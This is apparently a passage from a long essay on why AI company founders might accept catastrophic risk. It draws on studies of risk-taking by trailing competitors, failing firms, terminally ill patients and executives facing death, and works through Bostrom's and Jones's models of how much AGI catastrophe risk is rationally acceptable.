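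Weak companies may also suffer more from events outside their control. *Why Are Firms with Lower Performance More Volatile and Unpredictable?* examined 2,681 American companies from 1980 to 2010 and found that economic shocks did more damage to those already doing badly. Weak companies' profits would therefore swing more even if every manager had the same attitude to risk.

Cano Rodríguez and Núñez Nickel (2002), in *Is the Risk-Return Paradox Still Alive?*, argued that nobody can verify or generalise results based on the average and variance of returns. They wanted researchers to model each company's results over time instead of comparing companies. Andersen (2023), in *Background and Prior Studies*, notes that researchers with very different explanations arrive at comparable results. Volatile profits are therefore weak evidence that managers gamble because they are behind. Studies of particular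 decisions are more useful.

### Why a runner-up might gamble anyway

Even when researchers can observe the decision itself, a company in second place may have a good financial reason to gamble. Suppose two companies are racing to develop a product that will make the winner $100 billion. If the runner-up takes no risks, it will certainly finish second. It could instead stake everything on an untested design, with a 25% chance of overtaking the leader and a 75% chance of bankruptcy.

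The gamble is worth $25 billion on average. The runner-up should take it if a safe second place is worth $5 billion, but not if second place is worth $40 billion. The leader has no reason to take the same gamble, because it will win by carrying on steadily. So in a contest where the winner takes most of the prize, those behind should take more risk than those ahead, even if nobody feels that second place is a loss.

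Skiers seem to take more risk when they trail. In *The Influence of Ability, Rank, and Gender on Risk-Taking in Contests*, Feess, Jost and Müller measured risk-taking in the Ski World Cup by how likely skiers were to drop out. Those who placed lower after the first race took more risk in the second. But less able skiers also took more risk in the first race, before the event had put anyone behind. Their poor chance of winning by skiing safely explains this better than a feeling of loss does.

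The time left in a game also affects how much risk American football teams take. A team has four attempts, called downs, to advance the ball ten yards. On the fourth, it usually kicks the ball, but it can "go for it" by trying to gain the remaining yards, at the risk of giving the other team the ball in a better position. Lehman, in *"Going for it" on fourth down*, examined 24,357 of these decisions and found that, for a given level of performance, teams were more likely to go for it near the end of the game. A team that is ten points down early on can hope to catch up by playing normally, but with two minutes left it probably can't, so the gamble makes more sense.

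### A ranking with no prize

Brown, Harlow and Starks (1996) found that fund managers who are behind at mid-year make their funds more volatile in the second half. The managers might do this to earn a bonus, or just because they dislike ranking near the bottom. *Rankings and Risk-Taking in the Finance Industry* (Kirchler, Lindner and Weitzel, 2018) separated these motives in experiments with 657 finance professionals and 432 students. The detailed figures here come from the paper's 2016 draft, which has the same title and covers 204 professionals.

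The professionals played in groups of six. In each of eight rounds, they divided their money between a safe asset that paid 1.5% and a risky one that paid 3.6% on average, with a standard deviation of 15.9%. They could borrow to put up to twice their wealth into the risky asset. Each started with €90 and had a one-in-five chance of collecting the payout in cash.

| Version | What players saw and earned | Average share in the risky asset | Change for each place lower |
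|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | No ranking; they earned their own final balance | 87.8% | No clear change |
| Ranking | An anonymous ranking; they earned their own final balance | 104.1% | +5.7 points |
| Tournament | A ranking; only the top three earned anything | 110.8% | +7.8 points |

The leaders invested about 95% of their wealth in the risky asset whether or not they knew they were leading. In the ranking version, those in the bottom half invested 116% to 120%, around 30 percentage points more than people in the same positions who did not know where they stood. The comparison adjusts for each player's own returns, so the difference isn't just a response to losing money.

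This experiment separates the two explanations well, because moving up the ranking earned the players nothing extra. The ranking was also anonymous, so they could not have been trying to impress anyone. Average risk-taking rose only slightly further when the tournament version added prizes to the ranking, and that increase could easily be due to chance.

Even so, the result does not fit prospect theory neatly. Kirchler and colleagues describe an investor's satisfaction as

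u(R, b) + γ v(R − s)

where R is the expected return on her portfolio, b is the share she puts in the risky asset and s is the return she compares herself with. The first term is her ordinary concern for money and risk, the second is her feeling about being ahead or behind, and γ is how much that feeling matters to her. If γ is zero, a ranking changes nothing.

Kirchler and colleagues assumed that each further step behind hurts more than the last, not less as diminishing sensitivity would imply. They based this partly on an experiment by Linde and Sonnemans (2012), in which people who compared themselves with others showed the reverse of prospect theory's usual pattern. On this view, those furthest behind buy more of the risky asset because it pays more on average and they value the extra return most. So people can care about being behind for its own sake without finding a bad bet attractive.

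The effect isn't universal either. A tournament led students who were behind to take more risk, but a ranking without prizes did not. The professionals cared more about winning, perhaps because competitive people choose finance or because the job makes them competitive. Founders may well resemble them, but the experiments did not include any.

The response to trailing a rival also depends on what the ranking measures. In *Skill, effort, luck*, Krull, Pelster and Steinorth (2024) gave people starting sums that depended on their rank. When the rank reflected skill or effort, those in last place took 17.55 percentage points more risk than those in first. The gap was smaller when luck decided the rank, which suggests that people in last place were reacting to more than their smaller starting sum. A founder might therefore respond more strongly to a rival's lead if he attributes it to better engineering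 rather than luck.

A founder who trails a rival may take more risk even without an audience. Lindner, Kirchler and colleagues (2019), in *Social Status and Risk-Taking in Investment Decisions*, tested how publicly announcing winners or losers affected risk-taking among 864 students and 330 professionals. The announcements had little effect on the professionals, because those who were behind were already taking more risk for the sake of their self-image.

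### An old rival can matter even when the score is level

Rivalry, meaning a history between two competitors, can also increase risk-taking in someone who is not behind. *Going for It on Fourth Down* (To, Kilduff and colleagues, 2018) examined every regular-season game in America's National Football League from 2002 to 2010, including what teams did on fourth downs and after touchdowns. After a touchdown, a team can kick for one point, which worked 98.6% of the time, or try for two, which worked 45.7% of the time. On average, the kick was worth 0.99 points and the riskier two-point try was worth 0.91.

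Teams tried for two points 6.67% of the time against a historic rival and 4.86% of the time against other opponents. They went for it on fourth down 12.96% of the time against a rival and 12.10% otherwise. These estimates adjust for the score, the time remaining and team quality, so being further behind in rivalry games does not explain the differences. The gambles were no more likely to succeed against rivals. The link between rivalry and risk was clear only after the researchers allowed for differences between teams and between years, which makes it less secure.

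The researchers also ran an experiment with students at the University of Arizona, who played a card game against an opponent secretly working for the researchers. The opponent wore a cap from either Arizona State, Arizona's great rival, or the University of Colorado. In each round, a student could turn over up to 32 cards, of which 30 earned ten points each. Turning over either of the other two wiped out the round's points. Whoever scored more overall won an extra dollar.

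Students facing the rival turned over an average of 81 cards in the four rounds that counted, compared with 69 for the others, a difference of 0.68 standard deviations. Under the odds they had been given, stopping after ten or eleven cards produces the best average score, about 47 points a round. Someone who always turned over 17 cards, roughly the average per round against Colorado, would score about 36, and someone who always turned over 20, roughly the average against Arizona State, would score about 27. The game was rigged so that the losing cards rarely appeared, which may have encouraged both groups to continue.

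The students played before their opponents, so none of them was behind, and the prize was the same in both groups. Neither a feeling of trailing nor a rational need to catch up can therefore explain the difference. Those facing the rival had faster heartbeats and described themselves as more focused on achieving success, but no more focused on avoiding failure. But they answered the questions about their focus after the game, so an exciting run of cards may have influenced their answers.

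On this evidence, a founder in a long-running feud with a competitor might take more risk against that competitor even while he is winning. But football coaches and card players decide within seconds or minutes. To and colleagues suggest that rivalry may matter less when people decide in advance or take longer, as a founder usually does before building a data centre.

### When a competitor wins the award

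The closest parallel to a founder watching a rival succeed is a chief executive whose competitor won one of the "best manager" awards described earlier. *Ripple Effects of CEO Awards* (Shi, Zhang and Hoskisson, 2017) found that such executives at companies in the S&P 1500, an index of American stocks, made more acquisitions after the competitor's award than before it, especially if they had been likely to win it themselves.

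*Failing To Win Awards Can Drive CEOs To Risky Decisions*, a summary from Rice Business, the business school where two of the researchers worked, reports that acquisitions by the losing executives' companies rose 8.2% more in number and 70.9% more in value than those by comparison companies, which did not compete with the winner. The researchers generally compared the four years before an award with the four years after. The losing executives therefore seem to have increased the size of their deals much more than the number. Investors also reacted less favourably to these deals than to the same executives' earlier ones.

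Shi and colleagues think the executives made acquisitions to regain status, since a large acquisition attracts attention faster than a slow improvement in profits. The stronger reaction among near-winners also fits the idea that people feel a loss when they don't get something they expected. But near-winners usually have good records, so they might have made more and worse acquisitions anyway, like the successful executives in the previous section.

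The executives may also have been protecting their jobs. *Getting a sunburn from reflected glory?*, which covers 857 American companies from 2006 to 2015, found that boards were more likely to dismiss chief executives who had not won an award when competitors' chief executives had. An executive who expects to be dismissed if he carries on as before has less to lose from a bold deal. The award study therefore can't separate a feeling of loss from a sensible response to the threat of dismissal as clearly as the ranking experiment can.

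*Competing with Superstars* also found that the winners' competitors took more risk, but with better results. Their operating performance improved, they innovated more and their share prices rose. The two studies can both be right, because a company may overpay for acquisitions and still do better overall. Share prices rose more at companies where the chief executive was not well protected from dismissal, which fits the idea that job insecurity drives at least part of the response. A founder who controls his company's votes has little reason to fear dismissal, so he may react less than these executives, or react only out of pride.

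### Companies close to failure

People who are far enough behind to face ruin often become more cautious. Audia and Greve (2006), in *Less Likely to Fail*, found only six earlier studies of how companies' risk-taking changes when results fall below their aspiration level. Four suggested more risk-taking and two suggested less. One of the two was *Toward a Model of Risk in Declining Organizations*, a study of companies already in decline.

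Audia and Greve thought the difference might depend on whether managers focus on their target or on survival, the two reference points in March and Shapira's model. They tested this using data on 11 Japanese shipbuilders from 1974 to 1995. Expanding a shipyard is risky because demand fluctuates widely and the machinery is hard to use for anything else. The smallest company had 538 employees, and the largest, Mitsubishi, had 78,104.

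When returns fell below the company's own recent performance, small shipbuilders cut back and large ones expanded. The estimates imply that if return on equity were ten percentage points below that level, the smallest company would end the year with about 7% less machinery than otherwise, and the largest with about 31% more. Companies switch from cutting back to expanding at around 1,600 employees for machinery, but at around 6,600 for a broader measure of expansion. With another measure of profit, large companies showed no clear response.

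Lack of cash does not seem to explain the small companies' caution, because the estimates adjust for operating cash flow. But their caution may have been as rational as the runner-up's gamble. Expansion increased the burden of interest payments at small companies but not at large ones, so a failed gamble could have threatened a small shipbuilder's survival. Chasing a rival is likewise more dangerous for a founder whose company has two months' cash than for one whose company has billions in reserve.

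Falling behind other shipbuilders had no clear effect on expansion at companies of any size. Audia and Greve suggest that managers saw their own shipyards as too different from the others to compare. Greve had earlier found that comparison with competitors strongly affected radio stations, which are much more alike. Companies that sell similar AI models and publish scores on the same tests are probably more like the radio stations.

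## Risk-taking when death is near or on the mind

Some terminally ill patients seem to take more risks as death approaches, unlike the small shipbuilders, which became more cautious when failure threatened. Rasiel, Weinfurt and Schulman (2005) argued in *Can Prospect Theory Explain Risk-Seeking Behavior by Terminally Ill Patients?* that these patients may still be judging their health against an earlier, better prognosis. Their reference point may take time to adjust to a new diagnosis, and until it does, every realistic outcome feels like a loss.

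Suppose a standard treatment guarantees a patient two more years, and an experimental one offers an even chance of four more years or immediate death. The table applies the 1992 formula to years instead of dollars and uses the stated odds without adjusting them.

| What she counts as zero | Two sure years | The experimental treatment | She prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years, because she has accepted the prognosis | 0 | −1.2 | the sure years |
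| 4 years, because she had hoped for more | −4.1 | −3.8 | the experiment |
| 20 years, as before the diagnosis | −28.6 | −28.6 | almost indifferent |

A patient is most clearly drawn to the gamble when a good result would give her everything she had hoped for. If she still counts on twenty years, even the best result leaves her far short. The value curve is nearly straight that far below her reference point, so she hardly cares which treatment she gets. For the gamble to appeal, then, a patient must have lost something it could restore, which is the break-even effect again. Rasiel and colleagues' argument is theoretical and depends on whether people value years of life the way they value money.

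### Cancer patients and the long shot

The economist Darius Lakdawalla and his colleagues asked 150 cancer patients in treatment to choose between a therapy with a certain result and a "hopeful gamble" with the same average survival. Healio's *Survey* (2012) describes the two scenarios. Patients in the melanoma group chose between two years of survival for certain and a 20% chance of at least four and a half years, and seven in ten took the gamble. Patients in the breast cancer group chose between 18 months for certain and a 10% chance of four years or more, and 83% took the gamble. Overall, 77% preferred the gamble.

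The averages were equal, so the patients can't have gambled simply to get more time on average. But the gamble was fairly mild. If the luckiest tenth of breast cancer patients lived exactly four years, the rest would have to live nearly 15 months on average for the averages to match. That is only about three months less than the sure 18, though the loss would be somewhat larger if the lucky patients lived longer than four years. *Innovation in Cost Cutting Measures* (2026), a brief from Lakdawalla's institution, the USC Schaeffer Center, describes a starker choice between 18 sure months and an even chance of three extra years or none.

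The patients may also have gambled without feeling any loss. Prospect theory holds that people overweight small chances. On the 1992 estimates, they treat a 10% chance of a gain as about 19% and a 20% chance as about 26%. With those weights, the formula predicts that a patient would take both gambles Healio describes even if she counted every month as a gain. Patients might also prefer a small chance of long survival for practical reasons, such as the hope that a better drug will arrive in the meantime.

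Comparing patients with healthy people gives a better idea of how illness itself affects risk-taking. *Therapy Preferences in Melanoma Treatment* asked people whether they would accept a therapy with side effects for a 1% chance of longer survival. 24% of patients would, compared with 10% of healthy people and 7% of physicians. In an earlier study by Slevin and colleagues, 53% of patients accepted an aggressive therapy for a 1% chance of a cure, compared with 19% of the control group and 20% of cancer specialists. In both studies, patients were between two and three times as likely as healthy people to accept. This could be because they felt their illness as a loss, or because they had less good health to give up. The downside of these gambles was mostly discomfort, so the studies don't measure how readily people would risk the years they have left.

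Patients who gamble don't necessarily misjudge the odds, either. *Hope and meaning-making in phase 1 oncology trials* reviewed interviews with people who had joined the earliest human tests of new cancer drugs. Most accepted that the trial was not expected to treat them but hoped that it would anyway, and some described joining as a gamble. The reviewed studies reached different conclusions about how well patients understood the trials. Still, a person can clearly be realistic about the odds and hope intensely at the same time, so a founder who speaks hopefully about defeating death may or may not be overestimating the chance of success.

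### Years of life compared with money

Attema, Brouwer and L'haridon (2013), in *Prospect theory in the health domain*, measured the whole value function over years of life. They asked 80 business students in Rotterdam to imagine having exactly 30 more years in full health, followed by a painless death, which set the reference point at 30 years. The students then chose between imaginary drugs that would lengthen or shorten their lives, some by a fixed number of years and others by a number that depended on an even chance. The researchers adjusted the fixed number to find where each student was indifferent between the two kinds of drug. They left out seven students who had not understood the tasks.

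| Even chance of | Average | Sure gain the median student found equal | Sure loss the median student found equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years or none | 2.5 | 2.25 | 2.75 |
| 10 years or none | 5 | 3.85 | 5.75 |
| 20 years or none | 10 | 8.5 | 13 |
| 20 years or 10 years | 15 | 14.25 | 15.75 |

The students were cautious about gains, as people are with money, but they were also cautious about losses, where prospect theory predicts risk-seeking. The median student would give up 13 years for certain to avoid an even chance of losing 20 years or nothing. Under the formula for money, the figure would be about nine years. Only 6.4% of the answers about losses favoured risk, and no student was risk-seeking overall for either gains or losses.

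Diminishing sensitivity seems to have reversed. On the curve that Attema and colleagues fitted to the losses, losing a second ten years hurts nearly twice as much as losing the first ten, whereas with the money formula it would hurt slightly less. They suggest that losing most of one's remaining life may resemble financial ruin, the prospect that made most of Laughhunn's managers cautious. People also tend to give less weight to distant years, so each further year lost hurts more because it is closer to the present. But Attema and colleagues doubt that this explains the result, because it should have made the students at least as cautious about gains as about losses.

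The students were loss averse, but less so than people are with money. A lost year weighed 1.18 times as much as a gained year for the median student, compared with the average of 1.955 that Brown and colleagues found in their meta-analysis. The ratio rose with the stakes. The median student would risk losing about three years for an even chance of gaining 3.85, but only about four years for an even chance of gaining 8.5. Attema and colleagues think the students may have had a maximum number of years they were willing to lose, whatever they could gain. If founders have such a limit, a bigger promised gain would do little to make them accept an early death.

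The students made hypothetical choices, all with even odds, and some may not have adopted the reference point of 30 years that the researchers told them to use. Attema and colleagues tested whether students instead counted every remaining year as a gain, and this fitted the answers better for only one of the 73. They could not test whether students used the sure option in each question as their reference point.

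Caution may also depend on how many years or how much health a person has left. In an earlier study that Attema and colleagues discuss, Verhoef and colleagues fitted people's gambles over years of life with an S-shaped curve, which implies risk-seeking below some hoped-for length of survival and caution above it. They assumed that shape instead of testing it, but *Risk preferences over health* (Mulligan, Baid and colleagues, 2024) found a similar switch for quality of health, using a nationally representative American sample and a scale on which 1 is perfect health. People were risk-seeking at low levels of health, became risk-averse at 0.485 and were most risk-averse at perfect health. Their coefficient of relative risk aversion there was 4.51, compared with 1 for the logarithmic utility used in earlier examples. If this is right, the cancer patients gambled partly because they were very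 ill, and a founder in excellent health would be at the most cautious end of the scale.

### Executives after a death or a diagnosis

Chief executives are more like founders than cancer patients are, and some of them receive a sharp reminder of death while in office. *Independent director death and CEO acquisitiveness* (Shi, Hoskisson and Zhang, 2017) found that executives bought fewer companies after the death of an independent director, a board member who is not one of the company's managers. The drop was clearest for large acquisitions. In earlier work, the same researchers had found that executives bought more companies after a competitor won an award.

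The study covered 296 deaths between 2002 and 2012, according to Rice Business' *You Can't Take It With You*. The researchers considered two theories with opposite predictions. Terror management theory holds that people cope with the fear of death by clinging to their culture's values and building self-esteem, which for an American executive could mean chasing more wealth and status. Posttraumatic growth theory holds that a brush with death makes people reconsider what matters. The executives' behaviour fitted the second theory better.

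A board that has just lost a member may also take longer to approve a deal. The researchers reduced this problem by leaving out executive directors and independent board chairs, whose deaths are more disruptive. They also looked at executives who sat on another company's board when a director there died, and found that these executives made few acquisitions at their own companies afterwards. Disruption can't easily explain that. The effect was stronger after sudden deaths, as one would expect if shock was part of the cause.

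It is less clear that the executives had become more averse to risk. They may have wanted a quieter life, and large acquisitions take a lot of work. In a similar study, Guoli Chen and two colleagues found that companies did more for social causes after a director died, according to Chen's business school (INSEAD, 2019). A founder who reacted this way might put less effort into beating rivals. But if he sees AGI as his gift to humanity, the same reaction could make him more committed to building it.

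An executive's own illness is a still closer test. In *Reductions in CEO Career Horizons and Corporate Policies*, Aktas, Boone and colleagues (2019) studied 60 American chief executives who had fallen seriously ill in office or whose close relative had fallen seriously ill or died, comparing each company with similar ones before and after the event. Research spending fell by 0.75% of assets relative to the comparison companies, from an average of 6.52% before the event. Spending on buildings and equipment also fell, while payouts to shareholders rose by 2.45% of assets. Operating results and share prices improved.

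These executives did not risk the whole company when death seemed closer. But research produces returns slowly, so an executive who expects to leave soon has less reason to fund it, even if his attitude to risk has not changed. The sample also combines cases of illness and bereavement, and excludes executives who were replaced within a year.

An experimental drug might save the cancer patient who takes it, but no acquisition could bring back a dead director or cure the chief executive. The executive studies are therefore a fair guide to how a founder who is thinking about death treats AGI as a business, but a poor guide to how he would treat it as a possible cure.

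### Reminders of death in the laboratory

Psychologists have run hundreds of experiments in which healthy people think about dying. Typically, some participants write about their own death and others about dental pain, and researchers compare the two groups' opinions or choices. *Thinking about Death Reduces Delay Discounting* cites studies in which reminders of death increased gambling and risky driving among people whose self-esteem depended on those activities. This would be relevant to founders, many of whom may take pride in making bold bets. However, researchers have had great difficulty replicating the field's main findings.

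The reminders do bring death to mind. *Registered Replication Report* (Rife, Lambert and colleagues, 2025) covers a study of 3,447 participants, run by 22 laboratories in 11 countries. People who had written about death were more likely to complete word puzzles with death-related words, such as "coffin" for "COFF_ _". The effect was stronger when they did the puzzles immediately after writing. This confirms the first step in the theory, but it doesn't show that thoughts of death change what people value or how they gamble.

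Later steps have fared worse. In *Many Labs 4* (2019), 21 laboratories with 2,220 participants could not repeat a classic 1994 result under any conditions, with or without advice from the original researchers. Bayesian Spectacles' *A Bayesian Multiverse Analysis of Many Labs 4* describes a reanalysis of the data under many assumptions, most of which produced evidence against the effect. *A set of failed replications of the mortality salience effects* (Treger, Benau and Timko, 2023) reports more failures.

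Researchers disagree about how much of the older work to discard. In *Managing the Terror of Publication Bias*, Chen, Benjamin and colleagues (2025) reviewed between 643 and 825 studies, depending on the method. They concluded that some of the effects are real, but most studies were too small and many individual results may be spurious. They advise planning for a correlation of 0.18, at which a reminder of death would account for about 3% of the variation in people's responses. With only about 28 people in each group, the average study would detect an effect of that size little more than a quarter of the time.

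*R.I.P Terror Management* (2025), a post on the blog Replication Index, draws a harsher conclusion from the same data. After correcting for researchers' tendency to publish only successful results, it could not rule out that every positive finding was false. Apart from 15 studies with unusually strong results, it found little sign of a reliable group among the weak ones. Either way, nobody can safely use this literature to predict what a founder will do after thinking about death.

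The experiments on money are the most relevant, and they show almost no consistent effect. In 2011, Griskevicius and colleagues reported that reading a frightening article about violent crime had no overall effect on students' financial risk-taking, but that students who had grown up poor took more risk after reading it and those who had grown up wealthier took less. Pepper et al. (2017), in *The influence of mortality and socioeconomic status on risk and delayed rewards*, repeated one of the experiments with three British groups of 72, 159 and 162 people. Each person made seven choices between an even chance of £800 and a sure sum, which rose from £100 to £700. The article had no reliable effect on risk-taking in any group, and its estimated effect in one group was in the opposite direction from the other two. The study did not reproduce the link with childhood income either.

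Gladstone, Lehman and Decker found a weak version of that link among more than 1,000 American adults. Reading about death made people from poorer families slightly more willing to gamble, but people from poorer and richer backgrounds differed by less than one risky choice out of seven (Dolan, 2025, *New psychology research challenges influential theory linking childhood poverty to risk-taking*). Childhood poverty explained less than 1% of the differences in risk-taking, according to the University of Colorado Boulder's *How does growing up poor influence financial decision-making?* (2025). Mallory Decker doubted that effects this small would meaningfully change anyone's decisions.

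### From a dying patient to a healthy founder

A founder of 40 in good health can expect to live roughly four more decades, and one of 60 probably more than two. The cancer patients were choosing between outcomes that differed by a few years of survival, and most of those who lost the gamble would have died only months earlier than with the safe therapy. A founder who died in an AI catastrophe could lose nearly all of the time he has left. He can also wait some years for a safer attempt, which a patient with months to live can't do, although the delay would take up a larger share of his remaining life at 60 than at 40.

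The Rotterdam students, who imagined having 30 years left to live, are closer to the founder's position. They disliked gambling with large parts of their lives, even to avoid a loss. But the longest extension on offer was 20 years, and a founder may imagine centuries. The worst outcome was a life 20 years shorter, because earlier studies had found that the possibility of immediate death distorts people's answers. None of these experiments therefore includes outcomes as good or as bad as those in a gamble on AGI.

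Rasiel and colleagues' explanation for patients doesn't easily apply to founders either. A diagnosis takes away years that the patient was counting on, but a healthy founder has always known that he will age and die. He would feel an ordinary lifespan as a loss only if he had come to expect a longer one. *Where There's Hope, There's Life*, an essay on hope in medicine, argues that a sick person's reference point is normally their current health, so they take risks to prevent further decline but are cautious about trying to improve. If the same is true of a healthy founder, he could see ageing as a loss without expecting to live for centuries. But the decline is slow, and he may get used to each stage before the next.

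The patient studies would apply much more directly to a founder who became terminally ill while his company was deciding whether to release a dangerous system. Outsiders might not know he was ill. As Aktas and colleagues point out, American chief executives need not disclose a serious illness while they can still do their jobs, and Fiat Chrysler learned of its chief executive Sergio Marchionne's serious illness only after he died in 2018, though he had been treated for cancer for more than a year.

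Even then, the comparison would leave out everyone else. A patient who takes an experimental drug risks only her own life, and does so by choice. An AI catastrophe would also kill healthy children, who have far more years to lose than the founder and have not agreed to the gamble. People's attitudes to risk in their own lives may be the wrong guide here. *Prospect theory in the valuation of health* (2005) suggests that society's preferences need not match these attitudes and may stay largely risk-neutral, which would mean judging a gamble only by its average result.

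People sometimes gamble with other people's lives, as many did in Kahneman's disease problem. But everyone in that problem would have died if nobody had acted, so the gamble endangered no one who was otherwise safe. A founder who regards everyone alive as already doomed to die of old age may see AGI the same way. Most of those people, though, have decades left to live, and they would lose those years if the gamble failed.

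## Models of a gamble on AGI against death or a rival's victory

Researchers can't run an experiment that offers people centuries of life at a real risk of extinction, so they have used mathematical models instead. Most of these models contain no reference point. They compare what would happen with and without AGI to show how much risk a person could rationally accept. If a founder shares a model's assumptions and accepts no more risk than they justify, his behaviour needs no psychological explanation.

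### Forty years against 1,400

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, asks which launch date would give people alive today the longest lives on average. He assumes that without superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human), the average person would live another 40 years, which is roughly life expectancy at birth worldwide minus the median age. If superintelligence goes well, he assumes that medicine could hold everyone's yearly chance of dying at about 0.07%, the rate for healthy 20-year-olds in rich countries. People would then live another 1,400 years on average. If it goes badly, he assumes that everyone dies at once.

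Let x be the chance of catastrophe. Launching now raises life expectancy, compared with never launching, if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, which means x < 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%

The acceptable catastrophe risk is the highest chance of AI killing everyone at which a given decision-maker would still go ahead. For someone who cares only about average years of life, it is therefore 97%. The calculation doesn't depend on loss aversion or on feeling behind. It assumes that everyone alive will otherwise be dead within a few decades, just as the dying patient's decision to have an operation assumes that the patient will otherwise die.

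The acceptable risk depends heavily on how much life AGI would add. Bostrom also considers a case in which AI medicine never treats the underlying process of ageing, and people live another 60 years instead of 40. The acceptable risk is then 1 − 40/60, or 33%. If life after AGI were also twice as good, each year would count double and the figure would rise to 67%. An older person with only 20 years left who could gain another 20 could accept a risk of 50%.

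### How long to wait

Launching now and never launching are not the only choices, because researchers may be able to make AGI safer if they have more time. Bostrom's timing model weighs that benefit against the deaths that occur in the meantime. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before AGI (1/40), m₁ the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400) and p₀ the catastrophe risk today. If safety work removes a fraction g of the remaining risk each year, the risk shrinks continuously at the rate r = −ln(1 − g). The launch date that gives the longest average life is

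t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

or today, if the formula gives a negative number.

Suppose the risk of a bad outcome is 20% and falls by a tenth each year. Waiting a year cuts it to 18%, which raises the chance of a good outcome from 80% to 82%, a relative improvement of 2.5%. But about 2.5% of people die during that year. This loss nearly cancels the gain, and the best delay is eight months. The table gives the best delay for other cases.

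| Catastrophe risk today | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year | Risk falls 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | None | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | None | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 13.8 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |
| 95% | 31 years | 15.5 years | 4.8 years | 2.0 years |

(The table in the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* has 14.3 years where this one has 31, but that looks like a misprint, since Bostrom's own formula gives 31.)

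A short wait is enough if safety work is very fast, but waiting achieves little if it is very slow. When safety work advances at only 1% a year, the formula favours launching immediately, even at a 50% risk of killing everyone.

These delays are calculated for the whole world's population, assuming a death rate of 2.5% a year at every age. A healthy founder in middle age should be much more patient. Suppose he is 40, has a 0.2% chance of dying in the coming year, and sees that chance double every eight years. He can expect about 38 more years, close to Bostrom's average, but he is unlikely to die in the early ones. If catastrophe risk is 25% today and falls by a tenth each year, Bostrom's formula gives a wait of about three years and a launch at 19% risk. With the founder's own death rates, the best wait is about 14 years, by which time the risk is between 5% and 6%. Fear of his own death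 therefore gives a man of 40 a reason to want AGI within his lifetime, but little reason to hurry. Bostrom notes that people who are old or ill gain from an earlier launch and that the young and healthy can wait.

If people care 3% less about each successive year, centuries of extra life lose most of their value, and the acceptable risk in the now-or-never choice falls from 97% to 44%. The same impatience changes the best delay from none to 29 years if the risk is 50% and falls by only 1% a year.

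The second is that a tenth century of life may be worth less than the first. Bostrom models this with a curve in which a lifespan's value rises with its length to the power of about 0.74, a typical estimate from health economics. On its own, the curve lowers 97% only to 93%. But it also implies people would accept a 40% chance of dying today to double their remaining time, which many would consider absurdly high. Bostrom accepts that few people would take such a gamble on a coin toss. If the value of life rose only with the logarithm of its length, as in the textbook formula for wealth, zero years would be infinitely bad and no promised lifespan could justify any risk of immediate death. Reasonable-looking curves can therefore give almost any answer, and the data behind them come from people who were thinking about ordinary lifespans.

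In a more elaborate model, Bostrom separates the time spent developing AGI from any pause between having it and releasing it widely. He expects safety work to go fastest just after the system exists, because researchers can then test it directly and use it to help them. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to develop AGI quickly and then pause for a few months or years. A company with a lead over its rivals could pause by itself, which Bostrom finds relatively attractive because it needs no new regulator and the pause ends when a competitor catches up. He adds that any such lead is currently only a few months.

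Bostrom says that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. It counts only people alive today and treats the launch date as if someone could simply choose it. In a note to the online version, he advises readers not to fixate on the specific numbers. In the abstract, however, he describes even high probabilities of catastrophe as often worth accepting.

### What a reference point adds

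Prospect theory can show how much a founder's sense of gain or loss would change these figures. Suppose he sees only two choices, launching now or never, and treats the average lifespans as certain. If he measures gains and losses from the 40 years he expects to live without AGI, a successful launch is a gain of 1,360 years and a catastrophe is a loss of 40. If he already counts on the 1,400 years a successful launch would bring, never launching is a loss of 1,360 years and a catastrophe is a loss of 1,400. The table applies the 1992 value function to these numbers, without prospect theory's probability weighting. The function's parameters come from choices about money, so the results are only illustrations.

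| Life after a successful launch | Acceptable risk, no reference point | Present life counts as zero | Long life counts as zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years | 97% | 91% | 97.5% |
| 60 years | 33% | 19% | 38% |

If AGI would give a founder 1,400 years of life, his reference point hardly matters. If he thinks the risk is 25%, he should go ahead whether he sees the extra centuries as a bonus or as something he is owed. If AGI would give him only 60 years, he should refuse at the same risk if he measures from his present life and accept if he measures from the longer one. His feelings about ageing could therefore determine his choice if he expects modest medical progress, but if he expects ageing to end, the size of the gain determines it.

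In the table, a sense of loss raises the acceptable risk only slightly compared with the neutral calculation, by less than half a percentage point in the first row and about 5 points in the second. Counting the present as zero has a much larger effect and makes the founder more cautious.

Attema and colleagues' experiment with Rotterdam students suggests different parameters for years of life, including a loss-aversion factor of 1.18 instead of 2.25. Using that factor raises the 19% in the table to 32% and the 91% to 95%. The last column doesn't change, because both outcomes there are losses and the factor cancels out.

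The students' reversal of diminishing sensitivity matters more. If losing a second ten years hurts twice as much as losing the first ten, and the same pattern holds for larger losses, the 38% falls to about 18%. A founder who already counted on living 60 more years would then be more careful than someone with no reference point. The idea that people gamble recklessly to escape ageing therefore depends on diminishing sensitivity to losses, a pattern found with money that may not apply to years of life.

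### Extra wealth and extra years

For a founder who is already rich, the money he could make from AGI is a poor reason to risk dying. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Jones (2023) calculated how much extinction risk a society should accept in return for faster growth. The answer depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. With logarithmic utility, it loses value slowly, and in his simplest model people should accept a one-in-three chance of extinction to become 55 times richer.

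Jones finds steeper curves more plausible. One of them has the form

u(c) = 7 − 1/c

where c is a person's yearly consumption as a multiple of the American average, about $40,000. The average American scores 6. Someone with unlimited consumption scores 7, which is only a sixth more, so even infinite riches aren't worth much danger. With this curve, raising growth from 2% to 10% a year justifies an extinction risk of up to 4.9%, and immediate unlimited consumption justifies up to 7.1%. With a still steeper curve, the two limits are 1.9% and 2.6%.

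If AI also halves the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, doubling life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, the limits rise to about 26–30%. Extra consumption has diminishing returns, but a lower chance of dying from disease can directly offset a chance of dying from AI.

Jones notes that rich people should be much less willing than poor people to gamble their lives for higher living standards. The table uses his formula to estimate the difference roughly. It compares an average American with someone who consumes 100 times as much, about $4 million a year, and assumes, as Jones does, that without AI both would see steady 2% growth.

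| What AI would bring | Acceptable risk at $40,000 a year | Acceptable risk at $4 million a year |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited consumption, same life expectancy | 7.1% | 0.07% |
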